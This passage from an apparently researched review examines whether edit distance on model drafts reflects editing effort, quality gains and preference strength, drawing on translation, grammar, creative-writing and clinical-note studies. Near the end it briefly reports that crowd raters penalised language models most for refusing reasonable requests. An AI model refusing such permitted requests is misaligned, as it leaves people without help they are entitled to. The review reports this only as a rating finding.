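One decision can also cause several edits, each of which adds to the edit distance. As Koponen notes, changing the number of a noun may mean changing its determiner and adjectives too. On the other hand, more than a quarter of the keystrokes that Ahsan's team logged during post-editing only moved the cursor, and edit distance includes none of them.

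### Different editors

Edit distance tracks effort imperfectly partly because people differ. One translator in the English–Spanish study had an average HTER of 0.27 and took 2.4 seconds per word. Another edited slightly less, with an HTER of 0.25, but took 3.7 seconds per word.

Scarton and colleagues also tested how well one translator's data predict the average time of the other four. Each translator's HTER had a correlation of between 0.45 and 0.62 with the others' time. Correction time did little better, at 0.58 to 0.63, so even an exact record of how long one person took would be a mediocre guide to how long others need. In this test HTER also lost most of its advantage over the crowd workers' ratings, which had a higher correlation with time for two of the five translators.

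The way software presents a draft may also change the amount of editing. In *QE4PE*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) studied 42 professional translators post-editing from English into Italian and Dutch. The drafts came from NLLB, a model built for translation rather than a general-purpose chatbot. In the main experiment, 24 of the translators corrected the same biomedical abstracts and social media posts. Some saw plain text, and others saw highlights on words that might be wrong. The highlights were based on earlier editors' corrections, a model trained to find errors, or the translation model's own uncertainty.

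Translators into Italian changed 5% of the text without highlights and 12% to 16% with them. Translators into Dutch changed more without highlights (14%) than with them (9% to 11%). Each combination of language and display had only three translators, so individual habits may explain part of these differences. Even so, the edit distance for the same set of drafts varied by a factor of two or three between groups of professionals. Whether translators left a segment alone also depended strongly on who was editing. A statistical model of editing time explained 93% of the variation when it included the identities of the translator and the segment, and 41% without them.

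The effect of highlights on speed depended on the subject matter. Two-thirds of the translators who had highlights were up to twice as slow with them on biomedical texts, and two-thirds were up to three times as fast with them on social media posts. Sarti and colleagues suggest that highlighted medical terms prompt translators to check terminology, whereas errors of style in social media posts are quick to fix. If so, changing one word can take longer than changing ten.

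Edit distance should track effort less well as drafts improve. Editors make fewer changes to a good draft but still have to read and check it, so checking takes up a larger share of their time. A doctor may spend several minutes checking a long clinical note and find nothing to change, which gives an edit distance of zero.

### Correction time by type of edit

If some edits take longer than others, knowing the type of each edit should help predict how long a correction takes. Vadehra, Saunders and colleagues (2025) tested this on English grammar correction in *Time Is Effort*. They ran 5,789 sentences from two standard test sets through each of two automatic grammar tools. Eight professional editors then corrected the originals and the tools' outputs, 17,367 texts in all, while survey software timed them. The editors were instructed to make as few changes as possible. They took an average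 of 31 seconds to correct an original sentence and about 27 seconds to correct one that a tool had already processed.

After removing corrections that took more than 250 seconds and merging duplicates, the researchers had 14,112 sentences. They fitted models that predict correction time from the number of edits of each type, the number of words edited and the length of the sentence. Dividing the edits into finer types barely improved the predictions. A linear model with only the broadest categories, such as insertion and replacement, had a correlation of 0.559 with the actual time, compared with 0.565 for 24 grammatical types and 0.563 for a finer division with 55 features. The model's predictions were still off by about 19 seconds on average, a large error for sentences that took about half a minute to correct.

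These types describe grammar, such as a change of verb tense or a missing preposition. They don't distinguish a factual correction from a change of tone, so the result doesn't rule out that an edit's content matters more. It does show that the grammatical type of an edit is not enough to estimate how long the edit took.

The researchers also estimated how much each type contributes to the time, in seconds per standard deviation of the number of edits of that type:

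| Type of edit | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase or rewrite | 10.15 |
| Punctuation | 4.55 |
| Preposition | 4.03 |
| Verb | 3.37 |
| Noun | 3.23 |
| Spelling | 1.87 |
| Form of an adjective | 0.39 |

Rewriting has a much larger coefficient than anything else. But the coefficients measure time per standard deviation, not time per edit. A standard deviation is larger for edit types whose counts vary a lot from sentence to sentence, so a common, quick edit can have a higher coefficient than a rare, slow one. That may be why punctuation ranks above verbs, although inserting a comma is presumably faster than choosing a verb. Sentences that needed no correction took 3.3 seconds less than their length and lack of edits would suggest, and Vadehra and colleagues conclude that deciding whether a sentence needs correcting is a substantial part of the effort.

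### HTER and judgments of quality

Snover and colleagues introduced HTER as a substitute for human ratings of translation quality, which is closer to preference than effort is. They tested it on 100 Arabic sentences, each translated into English by two systems. Two judges had rated every translation for fluency and for how much of the meaning it kept. HTER's correlation with the judges' average rating was 0.63. Its correlations with the individual judges were 0.51 and 0.58, both higher than the judges' correlation with each other, which was 0.48. Snover and colleagues concluded that having a person correct a translation and counting the edits is better than asking for a rating.

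Graham, Baldwin and colleagues (2016), in *Is all that Glitters in Machine Translation Quality Estimation really Gold?*, thought this conclusion went too far. They pointed out that the experiment covered one language pair and two systems, one among the best and the other weak. Choosing systems from the extremes can inflate a correlation, because almost any measure can separate very good translations from very bad ones. They also argued that the judges were probably unreliable if HTER agreed with each judge better than the judges agreed with each other, and that coaching the editors to minimise HTER had biased the comparison with rival measures.

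Their own test covered nine language pairs and 131 systems, with 15 to 80 crowd ratings per translation and editors who had no coaching. HTER's correlation with the average rating ranged from 0.54 for English to German to 0.78 for German to English. The median was 0.65, close to the original figure of 0.63, although most language pairs had only 70 or 140 different translations. The results did not support the case for HTER over its rivals. When the researchers applied a version of BLEU, a score based on shared word sequences, to the same corrections, it did significantly better than HTER for two language pairs and no worse for the other seven.

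Graham and colleagues recommended direct ratings as the standard for testing systems that predict translation quality. Scarton and colleagues objected that ratings predict correction time less well than HTER does. The two groups disagree mainly about the purpose of the measure. An agency estimating the cost of a job needs to know how much effort the correction will take, while a reader using the translation uncorrected needs to know whether it is right.

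### From effort to preference

Scarton's team illustrate the difference with two machine translations. The first should have warned readers not to buy a product, but the system left out "not", so it recommends the product instead. An editor can fix it by adding one word. The second is a garbled sentence about battery life that needs at least five edits, although readers can understand it fairly easily. The battery sentence takes more effort to correct, but the product sentence would do readers more harm if left uncorrected.

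Vadehra and colleagues checked whether their estimates of correction time agreed with people's rankings of grammar tools by quality. The two agreed well for six tools on two sets of texts, where tools with shorter estimated times ranked higher (correlations of −0.96 and −0.71). In a different group of 12 tools, those with longer estimated times tended to rank higher (0.48). For another 15, the correlation was 0.18, or −0.1 after removing three outliers. The researchers compared each tool's output with existing corrected sentences instead of a new correction of that output, which probably penalised good rewrites. An estimate of effort can rank tools wrongly when people value changes that the reference text does not contain.

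Using edit distance to infer preference strength by way of effort takes two steps, from edits to effort and from effort to preference. If edit distance is related to preference only through effort, and the relationships are linear, the correlations multiply:

$$r_{\text{edits, preference}}=r_{\text{edits, effort}}\times r_{\text{effort, preference}}$$

None of these studies measured how strongly editors preferred their corrected versions, so the correlation between effort and preference strength is unknown. If it were 0.6, Scarton's figure of 0.69 for HTER and time would imply a correlation of 0.41 between edit distance and preference strength, or about 17% shared variation. The 0.54 from the English–Hindi study would imply a correlation of 0.32.

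The multiplication rule fails if edit distance is also related to preference strength in a way that doesn't involve effort. For instance, important corrections might tend to be short. If edit distance then correlates with effort at 0.69, and effort with preference strength at 0.6, the correlation between edit distance and preference strength could be anywhere from about −0.17 to 0.99. It is guaranteed to be positive only if the squares of the other two correlations add up to more than 1. With HTER and time correlated at 0.69, effort and preference strength would need a correlation above 0.72.

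## Does more editing mean more improvement?

Editing usually makes a model's draft better, and people edit bad drafts more than good ones. But the amount of editing is only loosely related to how much the text improves, and some people edit many times as much as others. The most direct evidence comes from studies that measured the quality of a text before and after editing.

### Professional writers and model-written paragraphs

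The closest thing to a direct test comes from creative writing. In *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) hired 18 professional writers to edit 1,057 paragraphs by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B, all models from 2024. The paragraphs averaged 205 words, and about four-fifths were literary fiction. To get realistic assignments, the researchers took published paragraphs, mostly from the New Yorker and the New York Times, had GPT-4o turn each one into a question, and gave the questions to the models. The writers made 8,035 edits, about eight per paragraph, and labelled each with one of seven categories, such as "cliché" or "purple prose" (writing that is too ornate). The collection is called LAMP (Language model Authored, Manually Polished).

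After editing a paragraph, the writer scored both the draft and the edited text from 1 to 10. Writers used this scale very differently (one writer's median score for the drafts was 7 and another's was 2), so the researchers rescaled the scores using each writer's mean and standard deviation. They measured edit distance in characters.

Writers tended to make larger changes to drafts they scored lower, but the correlation between edit distance and the draft's score was only −0.31, which means the two measures share about a tenth of their variation. This correlation may overstate the relationship, because the same person did the editing and the scoring, and gave both scores at the end. A writer who has just replaced half a paragraph may think worse of the draft for that reason.

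### How bad the draft was, and how much it gained

Preference strength depends on the quality of the edited text as well as the draft's score. A writer might change most of a very bad paragraph and still end up with a mediocre one, or make a decent paragraph excellent by cutting its last sentence.

*AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025), a follow-up by the same researchers, describes 1,282 pairs of drafts and edited texts from the LAMP data, with a score for each version. In one pair, the score of a paragraph about waiting in a car during a storm rises from 3.3 to 7.0. Anyone with the data could compare each pair's gain with its edit distance, but the published correlation is between edit distance and the draft's score.

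It's possible to work out what that correlation implies under different assumptions. Let *D* be the edit distance, *I* the initial score and *F* the final score, and let *s* stand for a standard deviation. The correlation between edit distance and the gain is

$$r_{D,\,F-I}=\frac{r_{DF}\,s_F-r_{DI}\,s_I}{s_{F-I}}$$

The published figure gives *r*<sub>DI</sub> = −0.31. The answer then depends on the final scores:

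| Assumption about the final scores | Correlation of edit distance with gain |
|---|---|
| The same for every paragraph | 0.31 |
| As varied as the initial scores, but unrelated to them or to edit distance | 0.22 |
| As varied as the initial scores and closely related to them (0.8), but unrelated to edit distance | 0.49 |
| As varied as the initial scores, and lower after heavy editing (−0.31) | 0 |

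The first row describes writers who work on each paragraph until it meets a fixed standard, and the last row describes writers who can't fully fix a bad draft. Both seem plausible, so the published correlation is compatible with either a moderate link between edit distance and gain or no link.

The follow-up also tests more directly whether quality rises with each edit. Chakrabarty and colleagues trained a reward model on the LAMP pairs and scores. They then undid the writers' edits to a set of test paragraphs, reapplied them one at a time, and had the model score each intermediate version. Each edit raised the median score by 0.2 points, or about 1.6 points over eight edits.

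Within a paragraph, more edits do seem to mean a better text. But the model had learned from the same corpus to score edited versions higher, so some rise was likely. The test also counts a changed word as much as a rewritten sentence. And 0.2 points is a small difference, so most readers would probably not notice a typical single edit. When the scores of two texts differed by 0.5 points or less, an individual expert preferred the higher-scoring one only 55% of the time, compared with 80% when they differed by more than 3 points.

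### The kinds of edits that bad drafts attract

Paragraphs with an initial score of 2 received 10.2 edits on average, and those with a score of 10 received 2.4. The correlation can be weak despite this large difference in averages because paragraphs with the same score vary a lot in how much editing they receive.

The pattern also depends on the category of edit. The most common categories were awkward word choice (28% of edits), poor sentence structure (20%), unnecessary exposition (18%) and clichés (17%). Higher-scoring drafts had fewer edits for awkward word choice and clichés than lower-scoring ones, but about as many for unnecessary exposition and lack of specific detail.

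These last two categories probably include many of the longest edits. Chakrabarty and colleagues note that adding detail usually makes a text longer, and removing exposition often means cutting a clause or a whole sentence, as Edit B does in the warfarin example. Fixing an awkward phrase can take only a few words. One writer advised changing "seemed to amplify" to "amplified", an edit distance of 3 tokens. Edit distance may therefore give the most weight to the edits that reveal least about the quality of the draft. That could be one reason its correlation with quality is so low.

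### What other writers thought of the edits

An editor's own scores are weak evidence that the edits helped. Chakrabarty and colleagues therefore asked 12 of the writers to rank three versions of a paragraph without knowing where each came from: the model's draft, a writer's edit, and a model's edit. Nobody ranked a paragraph they had seen before. Three writers ranked each of 200 sets, giving 600 rankings.

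The writer-edited version ranked first 65% of the time and had an average rank of 1.5. The model-edited version averaged 1.99, and the draft averaged 2.51 and ranked last 60% of the time. Other professionals thought professional editing improved these texts, so a preference pair made from a draft and its edited version usually labels the better text as preferred. However, the judges agreed only moderately, with a score of 0.505 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement).

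In half of the sets, the editing model rewrote exactly the passages the writer had changed. Judges liked the result no better than when the model chose the passages itself, and they still preferred the writer's version (1.53 against 1.99). Since both changed the same passages, the difference must come from the new wording. The types of edit were also similar. About 65% of the model's edits were replacements, 25% deletions and 10% insertions, compared with 74%, 18% and 8% for the writers. Two people could make edits of similar size to the same sentences and improve the text by very different amounts.

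### Gains in personal style, abstracts and code

At least one study correlates the amount of editing with a gain. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (Baumler, Bao and colleagues, 2026), 81 people edited drafts of personal texts, such as wedding vows and apology letters, to make them sound more like their own writing. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote the drafts from details the participants supplied. The participants also wrote some texts without help. The study used an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers that reflects its style, to measure how similar each draft was, before and after editing, to the participant's unassisted writing.

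The gain in similarity correlated with the number of characters changed (0.317) and about as strongly with the number of separate edits (0.306), but less with the average length of an edit (0.207). People who changed more tended to move the text closer to their own style, but the amount they changed again accounted for only about a tenth of the variation.

The embedding model's measure of improvement also differs from participants' own judgments. Their ratings of how well a text captured their style had a correlation of only 0.244 with the model's measure. By that measure, the edited texts were still closer to machine writing than to the participants' own, yet participants thought the edited texts represented their style as well as what they had written alone.

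A few characters can noticeably change such a measure. In one case, a participant added two lines to a draft, which raised its similarity from 0.57 to 0.80. When Baumler and colleagues corrected a misspelt word and added the missing spaces after two commas in the new lines, the similarity fell to 0.70. Three characters therefore accounted for 0.10 of the 0.23 gain, apparently because this participant never put a space after a comma.

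*Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) found that editing did not improve the overall quality of scientific abstracts, even though people made an average of about 300 edit actions per abstract. Only two measures changed significantly, both for AI-written abstracts. Economy of wording went up and "agency" went down. The weakest passages improved the most, especially when editors replaced text in place, while the strongest passages tended to get worse.

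Some of that last pattern may be regression to the mean. If quality scores are noisy, the passages that score lowest before editing will tend to score higher afterward, and the highest will tend to score lower, even if the editing makes no difference. But this doesn't explain the lack of an overall gain. If editing can make a good passage worse, then some preference pairs have the wrong text marked as chosen, and this can happen even when the edit is large.

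Edit distance does better for computer code. In *Aligning Offline Metrics and Human Judgments of Value for Code Generation Models* (2022), 49 experienced programmers judged how valuable a model's suggestions were. They nearly always valued code that passed its tests, but they often valued code that failed too, and they cared how much effort it would take to adapt. Test results combined with edit similarity (a score based on the edit distance between the suggestion and a known solution) matched the programmers' judgments better than either measure alone.

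A programmer who asks for a suggestion expects to correct it, so its value to them depends partly on how much work the corrections take. The same applies to a note's value to the doctor who has to sign it off, but not to the patient who reads it.

### Some people edit far more than others

To see how much editing depends on the editor, Chakrabarty and colleagues gave the same 50 paragraphs to three of their writers. One made 9.4 edits per paragraph on average, and the others made 6.0 and 6.3. The passages they edited overlapped moderately (0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1), but the overlap fell to 0.23 when the edits also had to be in the same category to count as a match.

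All three writers objected to the phrase "the numbers glaring back at me like an unsolvable riddle". The first kept the numbers but had them simply stare back, the second replaced the riddle with a longer image of numbers racing upwards, and the third deleted the whole phrase. The edit distances are 7, 11 and 10 words, ignoring capitals and punctuation. Two writers called the phrase a cliché, and the other called it unnecessary exposition. The distances differ because the writers fixed the phrase in different ways, and these differences don't show who disliked it most.

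Doctors differ much more in how much they edit. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, followed 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis, who used an AI scribe for two months in 2024. The scribe listened to consultations and drafted 7,545 notes. Its vendor counted the words that physicians added, deleted or substituted and divided the total by the length of the final note, which is HTER without shifts. Physicians changed 9% of the words in the median note and left 15% of notes unchanged, but the average for individual physicians ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%.

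The physicians also checked 356 drafts for errors and rated how much harm each error could cause if nobody corrected it, from 0 (negligible) to 5 (serious and imminent). They found omissions in 18% of the drafts, invented information in 11.5%, information that the scribe had wrongly included or attributed to the wrong person in 9.3%, and bias in 1.1%. Most errors were rated 1 to 3, but 19 drafts (5.3%) contained an error rated 4 or 5. One example given for a rating of 4 is an improper medication dose, the kind of error that Edit A corrects.

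Physicians edited 85% of the notes for which the vendor supplied individual figures, while only about a third of the drafts they checked lost any points for errors. Much of the editing must therefore have been for other reasons. The results by specialty point the same way. Quality scores run from 0 to 4, and 4 means that the physician reported no error with any risk of harm:

| Specialty | Median share of words changed | Median quality score (range) |
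|---|---|---|
| Family practice | 8.3% (571 notes) | 4.0 (1.8–4.0), 182 notes |
| Internal medicine | 9.5% (364 notes) | 4.0 (1.4–4.0), 115 notes |
| Pediatrics | 22.4% (4 notes) | 3.8 (3.0–4.0), 18 notes |
| Otolaryngology | 34.4% (21 notes) | 4.0 (4.0–4.0), 26 notes |

The ear, nose and throat specialists changed the largest share of the text and gave every draft they checked a perfect score. This is weak evidence because there were only three of them, and the edit figures may come from different notes than the ones they checked. Editing mainly for format or personal style could explain the result. Taylor and colleagues plan to correlate the vendor's edit figures with physicians' ratings, which would be a much better test.

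Specialty does not seem to explain most of the differences between clinicians. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (Cho, Guo and colleagues, 2026) sorted 207 clinicians at another Californian health system, the University of California, Irvine, into three groups by how they changed the everyday medical terms in AI-drafted notes. There were 175 moderate editors, 28 heavy editors who removed about eight times as many of these terms on average, and 4 clinicians who left all of them alone. The mix of groups did not differ significantly between specialties, but the result was close to the usual threshold (*p* = 0.083), so a modest difference is possible.

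Instructions to limit editing don't always work. For *Beemo*, a collection of edited model responses, Artemova, Lucas and colleagues (2024) advised 25 expert editors to change 20% to 40% of each response. The editors changed about 70% on average, though the amount varied widely between texts. They said that rewriting a whole section can work better than repairing parts of it, and that the core content usually stayed the same even when they changed a lot. These rewrites are more like Edit C, which changes the wording, than Edit A, which changes the dose.

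### What happens when edits from different people are pooled

Suppose a developer collects corrections from all the physicians in the Davis pilot and treats larger edits as stronger preferences. The lightest editor, who usually changes 1.9% of a note, changes 6% of one draft. The heaviest editor, who usually changes 69.3%, changes 35% of another. The developer would treat the second edit as the stronger preference because it is almost six times as large. But the first physician changed about three times as much as usual, and the second changed about half as much as usual. If edit size reflects dissatisfaction at all, the first physician was probably less satisfied.

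Pooling weakens the correlation between edit size and preference strength by an amount that is easy to calculate. Let *b* be the share of the variation in edit size that comes from differences between editors' averages. If those differences have nothing to do with preference strength, then

$$r_{\text{pooled}}=r_{\text{within}}\sqrt{1-b}$$

where *r*<sub>within</sub> is the correlation among edits by the same person. If that correlation is 0.5 and half of the variation comes from habit, the pooled correlation is 0.35. If habit accounts for three-quarters of the variation, it is 0.25.

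The LAMP result may have the same problem. Chakrabarty and colleagues rescaled each writer's scores but don't describe doing the same for edit distance. If a third of the variation in edit distance came from the writers' habits, an overall correlation of −0.31 would correspond to about −0.38 within each writer's work, which is somewhat stronger but still modest.

The weak and strong simulated users of Misra and colleagues wanted the same text but edited by different amounts. With real people, it's harder to separate editing habits from preferences. A developer can adjust for each editor's average amount of editing, but a doctor who edits heavily may also care more about notes than a colleague who signs them unread, and the adjustment would remove that difference too.

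The task also affects edit size. *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes model responses that paid annotators edited using other annotators' written feedback. The edits lengthened answers about code by an average of 782 characters, but answers to general questions by only 34. The researchers think that the editors of code added comments and explanations, or handled cases that the original had missed. Complete answers about code may just take more characters, so a developer who pooled these edits might wrongly conclude that people feel more strongly about code.

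### Edits that ignore what other people wanted

Early in the HelpSteer3 project, many annotators ignored the feedback and changed whatever they thought needed changing. Wang and colleagues classed these as bad edits and had annotators redo them. This produced 3,274 responses with both a bad edit and a good one, which can be compared.

Bad edits shortened the response by 122 characters on average, while good edits lengthened it by 33. The researchers suggest that annotators had an incentive to delete text because deleting is easier than writing. Like Edit B, a long deletion has a large edit distance but takes little effort, and an annotator may make one mainly to finish the task.

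The difference in length would not help a developer much in finding the bad edits. The average changes in length for good and bad edits differ by only about a fifth of a standard deviation, which was 804 characters for bad edits and 727 for good ones. Changes in length also understate the edit distance, because replacing a sentence with another of the same length leaves the total length unchanged.

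The annotators who made the bad edits may well have preferred their own versions. The edits were bad because they did not address the problems that three other people had found in the response. A developer who wants to know what other readers would prefer therefore has to ask those readers or find editors who share their priorities.

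## Which types of edit matter most to readers and experts?

An edit's type should be a better guide to its importance than its length, because how much text people change depends so much on habit. The evidence supports this mainly for experts, who strongly prefer text without serious factual errors. Ordinary readers often miss such errors. Edits of the same type can also differ greatly in importance, so type is most useful when combined with a judgment of severity.

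### Splitting a revision into labelled edits

Suppose one doctor makes all three corrections to the warfarin instruction. The edit distance is 29 tokens, and the dose correction accounts for one of them. To see what the doctor did, someone has to split the revision into atomic edits, each with a single purpose, and label them.

Jeong and colleagues used GPT-4o to do this for the assessments and treatment plans from their 30,000 patient encounters. The researchers then looked for patterns in its descriptions of the clinicians' intentions. These descriptions separated changes of meaning from incidental changes of wording better than the notes themselves did. They drew on the patterns and on earlier studies to define five types of clinical edit:

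| Type | What the clinician does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Factual error correction | Changes information that conflicts with the model's input | "50 mg" to "5 mg" |
| Omission correction | Adds relevant information that the draft lacks | Adding an allergy |
| Condensation | Removes information that is correct but not essential | Deleting repeated advice |
| Specificity adjustment | Replaces vague or everyday language with exact terms | "antibiotics" to "vancomycin" |
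| Confidence-level adjustment | Makes a statement more or less certain | "has sepsis" to "may have sepsis" |

Each edit also gets up to two further labels. A clinical edit is grounded if the model's input supports the change, and ungrounded if it doesn't. Every edit, clinical or not, is global if most clinicians would make it, and personal if it reflects the preferences of one clinician or group, such as for bullet points over paragraphs.

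None of these labels measures preference strength. A clinician may care a great deal about adding a new lab result that the model couldn't have known, or about making an edit that reflects personal preference. But a developer can't teach a model to know unrecorded lab results, and shouldn't assume that other clinicians share a personal preference.

The labels are also uncertain, because a language model assigns them. Jeong's team compared GPT-5.5's labels for a sample of simulated edits with experts' judgments. The model and the experts agreed on whether an edit was clinical in 75% of 24 cases, and on whether it was grounded in 78% of 150 cases for one set of drafts. They agreed on whether an edit was global or personal in only 52% of 25 cases. GPT-5.5 had labelled about half of those 25 edits global, so random guessing would have matched the experts about as often. The experts were unanimous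 on only 64% of the 25, which suggests that people also find it hard to tell whether others would share a preference.

The finding that more than 45% of edited notes contain ungrounded edits is an estimate. A language model flagged 57% of the notes, and one of the researchers checked 20 of the flagged notes and confirmed 80% of them. The estimate is therefore 80% of 57%, or 45.6%. With only 20 checks, the true figure could plausibly be between about 33% and 52%, or higher if the model missed some notes.

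### Training on raw and filtered edits

Real clinical edits are confidential, so Jeong's team trained models on semi-synthetic ones. Three small open models drafted summaries of hospital stays from MIMIC-III, a public collection of hospital records. GPT-5.5 then edited each draft to match a clinician's summary for the same patient, first in content and then in style. The added information therefore came from clinicians, but no clinician made the edits. Nurse practitioners reviewed 25 of the edits and judged them all reasonable.

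The researchers trained each model to imitate the edited summaries. Training on the raw edits brought the summaries closer in content to what clinicians had written, but also made them less accurate:

| Model | Match with clinicians' medical terms (0–1), before and after | Accuracy score (1–5), before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.229, 0.359 | 2.32, 2.14 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.253, 0.380 | 3.39, 1.94 |
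| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.290, 0.363 | 2.92, 1.95 |

The accuracy score measures whether the patient's earlier notes support the summary. Many of the simulated edits added details that were not in those notes, so the models learned to produce unsupported details.

The team then reversed the ungrounded edits in the training data and retrained the models. The new summaries still covered more of what clinicians had written than the untrained models' summaries did, with little or no loss of accuracy. Nurse practitioners compared summaries for ten patients and judged the untrained model better grounded than the one trained on raw edits in 80% of cases. They judged the model trained only on grounded edits at least as well grounded as the untrained one in 90% of cases.

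Also reversing the personal edits made two of the models more faithful to their input, but the combined filtering reduced the gain in coverage. Some edits labelled personal probably contained useful information, which is unsurprising if the label is little better than a guess.

Knowing what an edit did helped determine whether a model should learn from it. But the researchers didn't try filtering by edit size, so their results don't show that edit type is the better criterion. They also didn't weight the remaining edits by importance, so a corrected dose could count the same as a corrected date.

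### What clinicians change most often

Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, classified real edits by hand. Eight coders examined 200 notes by 73 clinicians at the University of California, Irvine. They found 713 edited passages and recorded what the edits in each one concerned:

| Subject of the edit | Share of edited passages |
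|---|---|
| Procedures, tests and lab orders | 40.0% |
| Symptoms | 30.3% |
| Medication | 27.3% |
| Diagnosis | 25.9% |
| Past medical history | 18.9% |
| Social circumstances | 17.8% |
| Terminology and abbreviations | 11.6% |
| Names and personal details | 8.8% |
| Certainty and tone | 7.2% |

A passage can appear in several rows. Most edits seem to concern clinical content, but the coding scheme exaggerates their share. It has seven codes for clinical content and none for layout or condensing text, even though Guo and colleagues found that clinicians often turned paragraphs into lists and cut repetition.

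Some edits to clinical content make a vague draft more specific instead of correcting an error. In the coders' examples, "cramping" becomes "cramping at night", and a diagnosis of "epilepsy" becomes "refractory focal epilepsy". This may help explain why the physicians at Davis edited drafts far more often than they found errors in them. Guo and colleagues did not check whether the drafts or the edits were correct, and had no record of the clinicians' reasons.

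Even a perfect count of edit types would not show which types matter most, because some problems come up more often than others. Suppose clinicians notice 10 wrong doses and correct 9 of them, and notice 500 clumsy phrases and correct 100. Rewordings outnumber dose corrections by about 11 to 1, although clinicians correct 90% of the wrong doses and only 20% of the clumsy phrases. To infer preferences from frequencies, researchers would also have to count the problems that clinicians noticed but did not correct.

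### Severity weights in translation

Translation reviewers often use Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a framework that gives each error both a category and a severity. The categories include accuracy, fluency, terminology and style. In *Preliminary Stage*, part of an MQM tutorial, the default penalties are 0 points for a neutral error, 1 for a minor one, 5 for a major one and 25 for the most severe level, usually known as critical. A project manager can also give some categories more weight than others. The basic score is

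$$\text{quality}=1-\frac{\sum_{c,s} n_{c,s}\,w_c\,m_s}{\text{number of words}}$$

where *n* is the number of errors of category *c* and severity *s*, *w* is the weight of the category and *m* is the penalty for the severity.

Suppose the warfarin instruction appears in a translated leaflet whose source text has 1,000 words. A reviewer marks the wrong dose as a critical accuracy error and the repeated sentence as a minor style error. The reviewer would also have worded the second sentence differently, but treats this as a matter of taste and marks it neutral. If every category has a weight of 1 and there are no other errors, the penalty is 26 points and the score is 97.4%. Each correction on its own would have this effect:

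| | Edit distance (tokens) | Penalty removed | Score afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit A (dose) | 1 | 25 | 99.9% |
| Edit B (repetition) | 12 | 1 | 97.5% |
| Edit C (rewording) | 16 | 0 | 97.4% |

The penalties rank the edits in the reverse order of edit distance. That order depends on the reviewer's judgments, and the size of the differences depends on the penalties, which are only weakly related to measured preferences.

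Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, had professional translators mark errors in translated news articles. They set the penalty for a minor error at 1 and tried values from 1 to 10 for a major error. They chose 5 because it best balanced keeping the ranking of translation systems stable with telling the systems apart. They didn't ask readers how many minor errors are as bad as a major one. They also dropped the critical level, because its meaning often depends on context and reviewers would probably disagree about it. *Are Large Language Models State-of-the-art Quality Estimators for Machine Translation* (2024) keeps that level and sets its penalty at 10. Depending on the scheme, correcting the overdose counts 5, 10 or 25 times as much as deleting the repetition.

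Severity matters much more than category in Freitag's scheme. A major style error gets a 5-point penalty, the same as a major accuracy error. Category changes the penalty only for minor punctuation errors, which get 0.1 points, and for passages too garbled to analyse, which get 25. A missing comma that changes the meaning, as in "Let's eat grandma", is penalised 5 points, so the penalties for two one-character punctuation errors can differ by a factor of 50.

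This limits what a developer can learn from edit types alone. In a hypothetical set of 100 factual corrections, 80 might fix minor errors, 15 major ones and 5 critical ones. With penalties of 1, 5 and 25 points, the average correction is worth 2.8 points, but the five critical ones account for 45% of the total. A developer who gave every correction the average weight would overweight the 80 minor ones and heavily underweight the critical ones.

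Grading severity is difficult too. *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which trained MQM annotators marked errors in the same German translations twice, two months apart. Only 29% of the errors overlapped with one the same person had marked the other time, and only 17% of all errors also matched in severity. Severity therefore matched in about 58% of overlapping cases, compared with roughly 56% expected by chance, since about two-thirds of the errors were minor.

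These translations were mostly good, with about one error for every two segments, so many of the errors were probably subtle. Annotators responded much more clearly to obvious damage. When the researchers replaced part of a translation with random words, the average penalty rose from 1.87 to 6.49 points, an increase close to the penalty for one major error. Severity grades are probably reliable only for mistakes that anyone would call serious.

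### Do ordinary readers notice factual errors?

MQM relies on trained reviewers to find errors, but many preference labels come from people with less training. Freitag and colleagues found that this difference can reverse a ranking. In a Chinese–English translation competition, crowd workers had ranked a human translation below all eight machine translations. Professional translators who marked errors ranked it above all eight and penalized it much less for accuracy. The crowd workers had compared each text with another human translation instead of the Chinese original, so they may have marked down a good translation for being less literal.

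Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, tested readers' priorities by planting errors on purpose. GPT-4 answered 40 general questions in 12 versions, including versions with false claims, spelling mistakes or bad grammar. The researchers checked the answers and edited them where needed. A group of 377 crowd workers and a group of 20 experts, all with at least a master's degree, chose between pairs of answers. Wu and Aji converted the choices into Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players, in which a larger gap means a more likely win:

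| Version of the answer | Crowd workers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1091 | 1162 |
| One minor factual error | 1074 | 1137 |
| Spelling errors | 1041 | 1138 |
| Several major factual errors | 1025 | 892 |
| Grammatical errors | 1015 | 1108 |
| Correct, but half as long | 970 | 1029 |

Crowd workers judged several major factual errors to be about as bad as poor grammar. Their ratings imply that a correct answer would beat one with major factual errors 59% of the time, counting a tie as half a win, compared with 83% for experts. The errors were obvious. For example, one answer about stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga.

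Crowd workers more likely missed the errors than noticed them and didn't mind. When Wu and Aji asked them to judge accuracy separately, crowd workers rated the short answers with major errors almost as high as the short correct ones (955 against 963). The experts' ratings are less certain than the crowd's because they rest on only 200 comparisons. Agreement between the two groups was barely better than chance.

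In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), one group of crowd workers marked errors of ten kinds in 900 texts, most of them written by language models, and another group rated the texts' overall quality. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the ratings most, and factual errors lowered them much less. But the study can't show whether style matters more than fact, because errors of grammar and spelling appeared in less than 1% of the texts. Factual errors may also matter more than the result implies, because the raters may not have noticed some of the errors that the other group marked.

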